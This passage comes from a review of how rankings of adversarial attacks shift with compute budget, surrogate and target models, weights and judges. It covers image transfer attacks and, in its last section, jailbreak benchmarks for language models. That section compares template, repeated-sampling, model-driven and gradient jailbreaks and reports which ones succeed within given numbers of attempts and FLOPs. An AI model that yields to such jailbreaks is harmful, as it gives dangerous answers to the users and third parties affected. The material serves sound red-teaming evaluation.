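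At ten steps, using 101 copies takes 1,010 forward and 1,010 backward passes per image. That is about ten times as many as with ten copies, so a small group may have to test at the low end of this range.

### Does input diversity explain DI's lead?

Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the variety of its copies. They measured this input diversity as the average change each transformation causes in the logit of the model's top-ranked class. The table lists their scores with the average success rates on the four undefended targets, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

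| Attack | Change to each copy | Diversity score | Success at 16/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | Resized and padded | 0.23 | 76.2% | 62.8% |
| TI | Shifted | 0.0017 | 72.6% | 57.8% |
| SI | Pixel values scaled | 0.00039 | 67.7% | 48.8% |
| VT | Noise added | 0.000091 | 72.7% | 52.1% |
| Admix | Another image blended in | −0.035 | 62.5% | 48.4% |

The score correctly puts DI first and Admix last, but it ranks the attacks between them poorly. VT's score is less than a quarter of SI's, yet VT has the higher success rate on all four targets at both limits. TI's score is almost 19 times VT's, yet their success rates are nearly equal at 16/255.

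Admix's negative score is also hard to interpret. PGD doesn't transform the image, so it would score zero, which is higher than Admix's score. But Admix beats PGD by eight points at 16/255. If only the size of the change matters, not its sign, Admix has the second most diverse copies and should not be last.

Positive and negative changes probably cancel out in the average. Noise that raises the logit on half the images and lowers it equally on the rest would score zero, even though it affects every image. VT's tiny score may therefore be a poor measure of how varied its copies are. The attack also depends on gradients, which the score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues argue that copies can look different and still give largely redundant gradients.

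Zhao and colleagues also suggest that moving or resizing the image works better than changing its pixel values. This fits the results at 8/255, where DI and TI are the top two. At 16/255, it fits DI's result but not the tie between TI and VT. DI's lead over these four attacks is well supported under these settings, but input diversity, as measured here, explains only part of the order.

### Is it the number of steps or the step size?

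Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, found a similar split between momentum attacks and the rest. They ran 30 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. To study the effect of adding steps, they gave all the attacks the same perturbation limit and step size. Most were close to their best at 50 steps and then levelled off. MI, NI and four other momentum attacks did best at ten steps, the number their inventors had recommended, and got worse after that.

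One of those four is VMI, which combines VT with momentum. Zhao and colleagues ran VT without momentum and gave it 50 steps. The right number of steps for VT therefore depends on the rest of the attack, and a rerun that takes the transformation from one paper and the step count from another may get a poor result.

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the momentum attacks were accumulating too many gradients and that this pulled the search away from the best direction. To test this, they kept the number of steps at 50 and changed the step size of MI, NI and a related attack, PI. For CWA, a momentum attack that uses several surrogates, they reset the running total of gradients to zero every few steps. With suitable settings, the 50-step attacks came close to or beat their ten-step results.

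Momentum attacks therefore decline over many steps because their step size and running total suit a short run. With adjusted settings, a long run need not hurt them, but the adjusted attacks needed five times as many steps to reach roughly the same success rate, so a group with little computing power has no reason to prefer them.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also reports that MI and CWA don't benefit from extra steps and need careful tuning of the step count. The attack it proposes keeps improving with more steps because they bring in more surrogate models. If each attack had only ten steps, the new one would lose much of its advantage.

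Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps for every attack. Unlike a single success rate, the curve shows whether an attack was stopped too early or had passed its peak. Plotting it takes little extra computation if the step size is fixed, since the images for all the shorter runs can be saved during one long run. If the step size depends on the total number of steps, as in Yin and colleagues' tests, each point on the curve needs its own run.

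### Are copies and steps part of the attack?

An attack's inventor could object that equal settings test a version nobody proposed. DI originally used one copy, and later attacks helped to popularise averaging over 20. If DI wins only with that averaging, the later researchers deserve some of the credit. The same argument applies to the number of steps, since MI was designed for short runs.

The objection is about more than credit, as SI illustrates. The original SI multiplies pixel values by 1/2ⁱ, with a different i for each copy. At i = 8, even the brightest possible pixel falls below one brightness level, so if there were 20 copies, most would be almost black. Zhao and colleagues instead used scaling factors between 0.1 and 1, which made more copies workable but changed the attack. SI's poor result at 20 copies therefore applies to their version.

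The objection is reasonable if the question is which published attack works best as released. It doesn't justify claiming that VT's noise is a better transformation than DI's resizing, because the two attacks also use different numbers of copies. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that all transformation attacks should use the same number of copies, with running time and memory reported separately. Inventors who prefer their original settings can still report how many passes each attack used, so readers can see that VT's 3.2-point lead over DI took 20 times as much computation per step.

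However, attacks that use the same number of copies can still need different amounts of computation. STM, another transformation attack, creates its copies by passing images through a style transfer network, and a count of surrogate passes leaves out that work. TI can use less computation because it can approximate the average gradient over many shifted copies by computing one gradient and blurring it.

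Two attacks with the same total number of passes may need different splits between steps and copies. A hundred gradients per image would allow 100 steps with one copy, 20 steps with five copies or five steps with 20 copies. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of steps with the number of copies fixed at five and tested the number of copies separately, so their results don't show which split is best for each attack.

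Generator attacks do most of their computation during training. A trained generator needs only one forward pass per image, fewer than any iterative attack. Several generator attacks were among the strongest in Zhao and colleagues' tests at 16/255. A group that can download a trained generator can run the attack with very little computation. If the group has to train one, which also requires additional data, the attack may take more computation than any other in the comparison.

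## How much does the ranking depend on the models used?

A small group can rarely test many models. According to *Models and pre-trained weights*, PyTorch's documentation for the torchvision image library, ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion operations for one forward pass on a photograph, and ViT-B/16 needs about 18 billion. Memory limits can also rule models out. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) collected 190 models but had to drop nine, some because at least one attack caused memory problems.

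To reduce computation, researchers usually use one surrogate, a few older networks as targets, small images instead of ImageNet, and undefended models instead of defended ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues note that the surrogate is commonly a single undefended ResNet-50. The older networks, such as ResNet, VGG, Inception and MobileNet, are convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters. Vision transformers, such as ViT and Swin, cut the image into patches and relate them to one another. An attack that works well against convolutional networks may do much worse against transformers.

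### The same altered images on twelve targets

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much the target network matters, because it tests each attack's images on many networks. They computed most of the attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 photographs and a perturbation limit of 16/255, with ten steps for untargeted attacks. The other targets were three convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

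The ranking of FGSM and I-FGSM reverses between the surrogate model and the target, as it did in Yin and colleagues' tests. On ResNet-50, the surrogate, I-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% of images and FGSM on 49.2%. On VGG-16, FGSM led by 54.6% to 36.5%, and it also led on the other eleven targets.

The average success rates in the benchmark include ResNet-50, which favours attacks that fit the surrogate closely. FGSM leads I-FGSM by 2.6 points when ResNet-50 is included and by 7.0 when it is excluded. The choice also changes the order of IAA and MTA, two attacks that alter the surrogate. IAA leads MTA by 48.1% to 47.0% with ResNet-50 but trails it by 43.7% to 45.2% without. This is because IAA uses ResNet-50 as its surrogate and succeeds on every image there, whereas MTA trains its own surrogate and has to transfer to ResNet-50 like any other target.

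The table gives average success rates for six of the strongest attacks, leaving out ResNet-50.

| Attack | Main idea | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Transforms and perturbs the input | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| DeCoWA | Warps the image | 96.9% | 70.5% | 60.5% |
| DRA | Retrains the surrogate | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| MEF | Looks for regions where the loss is flat | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
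| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine | 93.3% | 79.6% | 59.2% |
| BPA | Changes how the surrogate's gradient is computed | 92.1% | 58.0% | 51.9% |

Wang and colleagues advise comparing attacks only within a family, since attacks from different families can be combined. DeCoWA and L2T belong to the same family because both transform the input, but their ranking still depends on the models. DeCoWA is 3.5 points ahead of L2T on the convolutional networks and 9.1 points behind it on the transformers.

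Two attacks can also perform almost equally on a convolutional target but very differently against a defence. On VGG-16, BPA succeeds on 96.9% of 1,000 images and DRA on 96.8%, a difference of one image. Against randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, DRA succeeds on 85.7% and BPA on 33.2%.

Some rankings hold when the target model changes. OPS came first among the 19 transformation attacks on all twelve targets, although it beat DeCoWA by only one image on VGG-16.

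### One defence can't stand in for the rest

OPS and DRA have nearly the same average success rate against the five defences, but each does better against different ones. OPS leads by 5 to 14 points on HGD, NRP and DiffPure, which try to clean the image before a network classifies it. DRA leads by 10 points on an adversarially trained network and by 16 on randomised smoothing. A rerun with only one defence could therefore put either attack well ahead, depending on which one it used.

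The order of DI, which resizes the image, and TI, which shifts it, also depends on the target. DI beat TI by at least 12 points on all seven undefended targets, but TI won by 12.4 points on DiffPure and 3.7 on randomised smoothing. The benchmark's version of TI blurs the gradient, which makes the perturbation smoother and perhaps harder to remove. This can't be the full explanation, because DI did better against HGD and NRP, which are also designed to remove the perturbation.

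The success rates of I-FGSM and MI differ by 21 points on VGG-16, but on the adversarially trained network they are 39.7% and 40.6%. The gap is probably smaller in part because this network mislabels many of the photographs before any attack, and the benchmark counts those as successes.

### When the surrogate changes

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, varied the surrogate as well. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 attacks and 25 models. Each of ten models served in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. The main tests used 5,000 photographs that every target classified correctly, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps. They report the targets' accuracy, so the success rates here are 100% minus their figures.

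FIA and NAA both disrupt features in the middle layers of the surrogate. Combined with I-FGSM, they had these average success rates on the nine targets:

| Surrogate | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| VGG-19 | 28.1% | 21.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 16.2% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 19.7% | 36.1% |
| ViT-B | 23.9% | 35.0% |
| Average over all ten surrogates | 19.9% | 27.4% |

FIA wins only on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, two of the most popular surrogates. NAA wins on the other eight, sometimes by more than ten points.

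Changing the surrogate can reverse a method's effect. Li and colleagues built a stronger base attack from several image transformations and a form of momentum, then added other methods to it, including LinBP, which skips certain nonlinear functions when it computes the gradient. Adding LinBP raised the base attack's success rate from 66.4% to 81.2% with ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, but lowered it from 47.0% to 9.9% with EfficientNetV2-M.

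Such a reversal can occur even between models with the same architecture but different training, such as ViT-B and DeiT-B. SE, a method designed for vision transformers, raised the base attack's success rate from 63.4% to 81.4% on DeiT-B but lowered it from 67.3% to 64.1% on ViT-B.

The surrogate that looks best depends on the target models. Li and colleagues used one attack, SGM, to make adversarial images on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B. Against VGG-19, the ResNet-50 images succeeded 97.3% of the time and the ViT-B images 71.7%. Against the transformer Swin-B, the ViT-B images succeeded 76.7% of the time and the ResNet-50 images 52.3%. ViT-B was slightly better on average, but a group that tested only older convolutional targets would have concluded that ResNet-50 was far better.

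Old target models can also make generator attacks, which appeal to groups with little computing power, look better than they are. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a generator attack called GAPF narrowly beat Li and colleagues' base attack on VGG-19, by 93.8% to 92.9%. On ViT-B, GAPF scored 14.2% and the base attack scored 50.5%.

The choice of surrogate also limits which baselines a group can run. SGM relies on skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, and VGG-19 has none. SE needs a transformer or a network with a similar layout.

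Attacking several surrogates at once makes the result less dependent on any one of them. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MI with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate succeeded on an average of 22.8% of images across the four transformers. Averaging over four convolutional surrogates raised this to 54.4%. However, every step then needs passes through four networks, and none of the four can serve as a fair target.

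Results obtained with many surrogates may not carry over to other settings. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks in settings with similar surrogates, mixed surrogates and robust targets, and reports that the attacks failed to generalise to the harder settings. Many of them also query the target to refine the perturbation, but the paper found that these queries brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims.

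### Undefended surrogates understate the threat to defended targets

Most tests of transfer attacks use undefended surrogates, even when the targets are defended. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks with both kinds of surrogate on 181 models. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, they measured how much each attack raised the targets' error rate. The table shows the increase in percentage points for six of the attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with the median robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

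| Attack | Undefended surrogate, undefended targets | Undefended surrogate, defended targets | Defended surrogate, undefended targets | Defended surrogate, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 92.5 | 3.1 | 85.9 | 6.4 |
| AutoAttack | 90.6 | 1.6 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Admix | 90.3 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 15.6 |
| PGN | 89.4 | 3.7 | 19.5 | 16.0 |
| OPS | 81.6 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| VNI-FGSM | 79.6 | 3.4 | 23.8 | 17.2 |

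With undefended surrogates, no attack raised the defended targets' error rate by more than 4.6 points. With the defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM raised it by 17.2 points, 3.73 times as much. Fenaux and colleagues report a corresponding ratio of 2.15 on ImageNet.

The ranking also changes when the models are defended. Of the nine attacks, LGV ranks first and VNI-FGSM sixth when all surrogates and targets are undefended, and the two swap places when all are defended. Part of this change may be due to differences in the surrogates, because each attack in the undefended tests used the ones from its original paper where the paper named them.

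Unusually, LGV remains strong against undefended targets even with a defended surrogate. Before the attack, it continues to train the surrogate without any defence, at a high learning rate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this extra training removes some of the surrogate's robustness, which would also explain why LGV gains so little against defended targets.

Djilani and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for attacks with one surrogate by using a plain and a robust version of the same architecture. They tested 13 main attacks on ImageNet at 4/255, including some that query the target. Across the attacks, robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 6.4 points on robust targets but lowered it by 35.2 points on an undefended ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50, LGV lost only about six points, while TREMBA, which combines surrogates with queries, lost 22. TREMBA was slightly ahead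 of LGV with plain surrogates but well behind it with robust ones.

An attack can succeed far less often when the target is defended. LGV succeeded on about 90% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 but on only 2.9% against an adversarially trained one. Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, did best against the adversarially trained model, at 16.1%.

One result from TA-Bench seems to contradict these findings. Li and colleagues found that using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate raised I-FGSM's success on ordinary targets from 12.2% to 52.5%, but lowered the success of their stronger base attack from 64.3% to 57.0%. The surrogate's effect therefore depends on the base attack. It may also depend on the strength of the adversarial training, since Djilani and colleagues distinguish their highly robust surrogates from the mildly robust ones that had helped in earlier work.

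### Small images in place of ImageNet

CIFAR-10 images have about a fiftieth as many pixel values as a standard ImageNet input, so attacking them takes less computation, but the ranking may not hold on ImageNet. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests with undefended surrogates and targets, LGV came first of nine on CIFAR-10 and fifth on ImageNet, while AutoAttack fell from second to seventh. The two datasets had different models and perturbation limits (8/255 and 4/255), so image size is not the only possible cause. In AttackBench's white-box tests, two versions of APGD also scored about the same on most CIFAR-10 networks but very differently on ImageNet.

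Even two studies that both use ImageNet can rank attacks differently. Admix beat OPS by three points in Fenaux and colleagues' tests on undefended models, but OPS beat Admix by more than 18 points on every target in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The studies used different surrogates, targets and perturbation limits, and the published results don't show how much each difference contributed.

### Two networks with the same name

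A rerun can use the same architecture as the original comparison and still attack a different model, because the weights differ. Torchvision offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, and PyTorch's *resnet50* lists their accuracies as 76.1% for version 1 and 80.9% for version 2. Both have 25.6 million parameters. Version 2 comes from a newer training procedure, which PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes as part of an effort to provide better ready-made models.

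Wang and colleagues say that the newer ResNet weights are more robust because they were trained on more heavily altered images. A target with these weights may therefore be harder to attack than the one in the original study. If ResNet-50 is the surrogate, the new weights change the attack and can affect its success on every target.

Updating an old script can easily change the weights by accident. The older command, "pretrained=True", which PyTorch has deprecated, loads version 1, while the current setting, "DEFAULT", loads version 2. PyTorch warns that "DEFAULT" may point to different weights in future releases. If the script names no weights, torchvision creates an untrained network with random weights. Such a network mislabels almost every photograph, so nearly any attack would appear to work if the test counts every wrong label as a success.

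ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2 have newer weights, but VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-18 still have only one standard set. Selecting "DEFAULT" for every network can therefore make one target harder to attack and leave another unchanged.

The two versions of ResNet-50 also use different image preparation. Version 1 resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and version 2 to 232, and both then crop the centre to 224 × 224. Li and colleagues found that I-FGSM's average success rate with a ResNet-50 surrogate was 13.8% when the test skipped each target's normal preparation and 12.2% when it didn't. The original test may therefore slightly overstate the attack's success rate if it fed the images in directly.

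Other libraries offer more versions of ResNet-50. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) introduced three training procedures for the timm library, lasting 100, 300 and 600 passes through the training data. Li and colleagues took their models from timm, so their ResNet-50 may differ from torchvision's.

Wang and colleagues recommend the newer torchvision weights for future tests. That makes sense for a new benchmark, but a group checking a published ranking should first use the original weights. It can then repeat the test with the newer ones to see whether the ranking changes. With either set, it should record the library version, the exact name of the weights and the accuracy on unaltered images.

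### Choosing a small but varied set

In a transfer attack, adding targets takes much less computation than adding surrogates. Computing the attack can take hundreds of passes through the surrogate for each image, but testing the result on another target takes only one forward pass, or a few more if the target is a defence that processes several copies of the image. A white-box attack has to be computed again for each new target.

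The targets should differ enough to reveal different weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OPS, DeCoWA, BSR, L2T and SIA are the top five transformation attacks, in that order, on both VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, so testing on both adds little to that part of the ranking. On Swin, DeCoWA drops from second to seventh. A useful small set could contain MobileNet-v2, Swin, an adversarially trained network and a defence that cleans the image.

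The robust target can be small. Djilani and colleagues tested three networks with the same kind of adversarial training. Square Attack, SignFlip and TREMBA were the top three attacks on both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50-2, although an ordinary ResNet-18 needs less than a sixth as many operations per pass. The attacks that relied on transfer alone all scored below 3%, too close together to rank reliably on either network.

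A high place on a robustness leaderboard is not enough reason to choose a defence. Djilani and colleagues found that the model ranked second on RobustBench's ImageNet list was more vulnerable to several transfer attacks than much older defences were. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and they suspect the ordinary network allowed the attacks to succeed.

A reasonable minimum set of surrogates is one convolutional network and one transformer, plus a robust network if any target is defended. The robust surrogate need not be the most robust one available. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten and found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and how often its adversarial images fooled other defended models, although ten are too few to rule out a moderate link. If there is time for only one surrogate, it should be named in the result, as in "FIA beats NAA when both use ResNet-50".

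Reporting each target separately, or averaging within each network type first, prevents several similar networks from determining the ranking. The group should also choose its models before seeing any results, because anyone choosing from Wang and colleagues' twelve targets afterwards could put either DeCoWA or L2T ahead.

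## Do rankings of attacks on language models hold under a shared budget?

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. The attacker changes text instead of pixel values, so there is usually no perturbation limit. Comparisons depend on how many attempts each attack gets and how much computation an attempt takes. When researchers gave eight jailbreaks the same number of attempts, one ranked first at every number from 1 to 100, but most of the others changed rank as the number increased.

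The attacks fall into four families. Fixed templates are prewritten prompts that can be used with any request. Repeated sampling submits the same request many times, sometimes with small random changes. In model-driven search, another language model proposes prompts and often revises them after seeing the target's responses. Gradient search uses the target's weights, as white-box attacks on images do.

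### Success within K attempts

The success rate for a jailbreak is usually the share of requests for which at least one response passes the judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers can therefore raise a success rate just by allowing more attempts per request.

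Suppose every attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success has the same form as for random restarts of an image attack:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, making 90 attempts raises the chance of at least one success to about 60%, without making any single attempt more effective.

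Some published comparisons give attacks unequal budgets. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for a sampling attack and 31% for a gradient search on the same model. As Chouldechova and colleagues explain, the sampling attack drew 392 responses to each request and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while the gradient search drew only one response. With 392 responses, even a 1% chance per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The computation was uneven too, because the gradient search ran for 500 steps to produce its one prompt, so the 58-point gap doesn't show which attack is better.

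Repeating a plain request many times can work almost as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B and drew 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes the output more random. The success rate was 83%. In an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests were also fairly harmless. For example, only one of the ten about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

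### Why real attacks depart from the formula

The formula describes a single request. When requests differ in difficulty, their average success rate rises more slowly with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the success rate after 90 attempts is 42% instead of 60%, and it can never pass 50%.

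*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The expected share of requests that still resist after N attempts is then

Γ(a + b) · Γ(b + N) / ( Γ(b) · Γ(a + b + N) )

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When a is 1, this simplifies to b / (b + N). With b = 99, the average chance per attempt is again 1%, but 90 attempts succeed on only 48% of the requests, and reaching 90% takes 891 attempts. If every request had the same 1% chance, 230 would be enough.

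Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated attacks on several models, using 159 requests. On each request, the chance of failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average across requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests with tiny chances of success made up most of the remaining failures. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, leaving no very hard requests to slow the average.

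When some requests are harder than others, the ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one attack succeeds 40% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest, while another succeeds 5% of the time on all of them. With one attempt per request, the first would succeed on 20% of requests and the second on 5%. With 20 attempts per request, the rates would be about 50% and 64%.

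Model-driven search departs from the formula for another reason. It is often adaptive, meaning that each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones, so the attempts aren't independent. The chance of success within K attempts becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

where each p is the chance that an attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. These chances rise if the target's refusals help the search find better prompts, and they fall if the search gets stuck. A short run of an adaptive attack is therefore a poor guide to a longer one.

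### Eleven attacks with equal numbers of calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) reran 11 published attacks, each with the same limit on target calls. A target call is one response from the attacked model, including refusals and responses used only to warm up an attack. Each attack stopped at the first response that the judge, the safety classifier Llama Guard 4, marked as a success. Three attacks were sets of fixed templates, one was repeated sampling, and seven were searches that used Qwen2.5-7B to propose prompts.

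In a test of 200 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the searches succeeded on 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for repeated sampling. After 100 calls, repeated sampling was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%, a difference of nine requests.

The order of the attacks also changed in average results over five target models on a different set of 100 requests. The table shows repeated sampling and four of the searches. Search B is the search used in the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B.

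| Target calls allowed | Search A | Search B | Search C | Search D | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 29.8% | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 36.8% | 33.4% | 38.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 55.0% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 54.4% | 77.2% | 78.6% |

Search A came first throughout. Search C was last of the eight sampling and search attacks with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Results also differed between targets, which the averages don't show. On GPT-4o, for example, Search B still led sampling by 87% to 57% after 100 calls.

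To check how much the curves depend on the particular requests, He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the targets. The curves kept their overall shapes, although the ranges for some attacks overlapped at individual limits. Resampling doesn't show how much the results would vary if the attacks were run again.

Fixed templates did well with very few calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single template succeeded on 62% of the 200 requests. A set of eight averaged 90.7% across the five models, compared with 81.3% for repeated sampling with 100 calls. He and colleagues ran the targets at their least random setting and tried each template only once, so a higher call limit would not have raised the templates' scores. But call counts don't include the human work of writing the templates.

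Search A did not keep its first place on every model. With 20 calls, Search B had a higher success rate than Search A on GPT-5 (50% to 31%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (43% to 21%), but Search A led on Gemini 3.1 Pro (54% to 12%). This test used GPT-4o as the judge instead of Llama Guard 4. The change of judge is probably not the main reason for the different ranking, because Search A still led by 36 and 52 points on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models when GPT-4o was the judge.

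The results also depend on the model that drives the search, much as transfer attacks depend on the surrogate. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B, Search D's average after 100 calls fell from 77.2% to 66.4% and Search B's fell from 71.6% to 68.8%, which put Search B ahead.

### A change of protocol reverses a ranking

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) adapted eight attacks to the models and computing resources they had, much as a small group would. They did not try to reproduce the original papers' success rates. They tested the attacks on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Because they used only 50 requests, chance alone could produce a gap of several percentage points.

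On one target, Vicuna-7B, a fixed template succeeded on 32% of the requests with one response per request. A model-driven search succeeded on 64%, with five separate runs per request and up to five rounds of revision in each run. Nguyen and colleagues then limited each attack to five responses per request. The template's success rate rose to 66%, and the search's fell to 16%.

The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The template got four more responses, but the search lost four of its five starting points as well as up to 20 of its 25 responses. If its one remaining run starts badly, no other run can make up for it. The limit also doesn't count calls in which the target model rewrites prompts and checks for refusals, so the two attacks still did different amounts of computation.

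The template's gain is smaller than the simple formula predicts. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, five responses would succeed on 85% of the requests, but the actual figure is 66%. Differences in difficulty between requests would produce a shortfall like this.

Testing fewer settings or starting points can understate an attack's success more than repeating each one fewer times. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested variants of two attacks and found that the best single setting failed on some requests where other settings succeeded. A group that keeps only the best setting may therefore understate what the attack can do, even if it makes the same number of attempts.

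### How the judge changes the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues scored their attacks with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. The second, a fine-tuned classifier, gives each response a risk score. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, follows written instructions to check whether a response is specific and convincing. The table shows the success rates of five of the attacks, averaged over the three targets.

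| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixed template | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Second fixed template | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| First model-driven attack | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Second model-driven attack | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Of the eight attacks, the first template ranks highest under keyword matching and the classifier but lowest under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this template and found that 31 only restated the request. Keyword matching counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

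Qwen3-30B isn't always the strictest judge, since it scores the second template at 37.3% and the classifier scores it at zero. Without reliable human labels, we can't tell which judge is right. Qwen3-30B also helped run both model-driven attacks in the table, so it is not an independent judge of them.

For a single attempt, the effect of judge errors is easy to calculate. If s is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected measured rate is

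t·s + f·(1 − s)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge marks 90% of real successes (t) and 30% of failures (f) as successes on one model, but 76% and 16% on the other. The values of t and f can also differ between two attacks on the same model, because the attacks produce different kinds of responses.

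With many attempts, false positives accumulate along with real successes. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses has about a 60% chance of accepting at least one out of 90. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unmodified requests. The success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 50% under Qwen3-30B, and about 42% by their own informal reading. With one response per request, it had been 0% under all three. Repetition therefore seems to have produced real successes, but keyword matching counted roughly twice as many as there were.

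*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels for 6,642 responses and found that the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. In one comparison, correcting for false positives moved repeated sampling from the best attack to the worst. Averaging the scores of several judges did not solve the problem, because judges can make the same mistakes.

These results probably make automatic judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had marked as harmful, which leaves out most of the easily recognised refusals. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of marked responses that people confirmed. This can lower the rate too much when a request has several marked responses, since one confirmed response is enough for the request to count as a success.

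The problem still matters for the reversal on Llama 3.1 8B, where repeated sampling finished only 4.5 points ahead of Search B. Both attacks stopped at the first response that Llama Guard 4 accepted as a success. If the classifier made more false positives on sampling's responses than on Search B's, that could explain sampling's lead. Search B's early lead of 17 points after five calls is harder to explain this way.

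### Target calls or arithmetic operations?

An attack that makes few target calls may still need a lot of computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore compare attacks by floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A forward pass through a language model takes about

2 · N · L

A forward pass takes about 2NL floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens, or word pieces, that the model processes. A backward pass takes about twice as many. For every step of an attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the FLOPs used by the target model, the judge and any model that drives the search. Each step of their gradient search computes a gradient and tests 128 candidate prompts, which together take as much computation as 131 forward passes over the prompt.

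They ran one attack from each of three families for up to ten steps on 200 requests. The table gives results for three targets, with computation per request in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs).

| Target | Measure | Templates | Model-driven search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-DPO | Success after 10 steps | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| | TFLOPs to reach 50% | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Success after 10 steps | 94% | 97% | 73% |
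| | TFLOPs to reach 50% | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Success after 10 steps | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| | TFLOPs to reach 50% | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |

Model-driven search has the highest success rate after ten steps on all three targets, but templates reach 50% with less computation. The ranking may change because the unit changes from steps to FLOPs, or because success rates are measured at the end of the run, while FLOPs are counted only until an attack has succeeded on half of the requests. Templates may also reach that point in fewer calls. On four of the other models in the study, templates did better on both measures.

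Gradient search was at a disadvantage in this test because it ran for only ten steps. Nguyen and colleagues ran it for 250, and Huang and colleagues ran it for 500. Its low success rates here are therefore weak evidence of how well it does in a full run.

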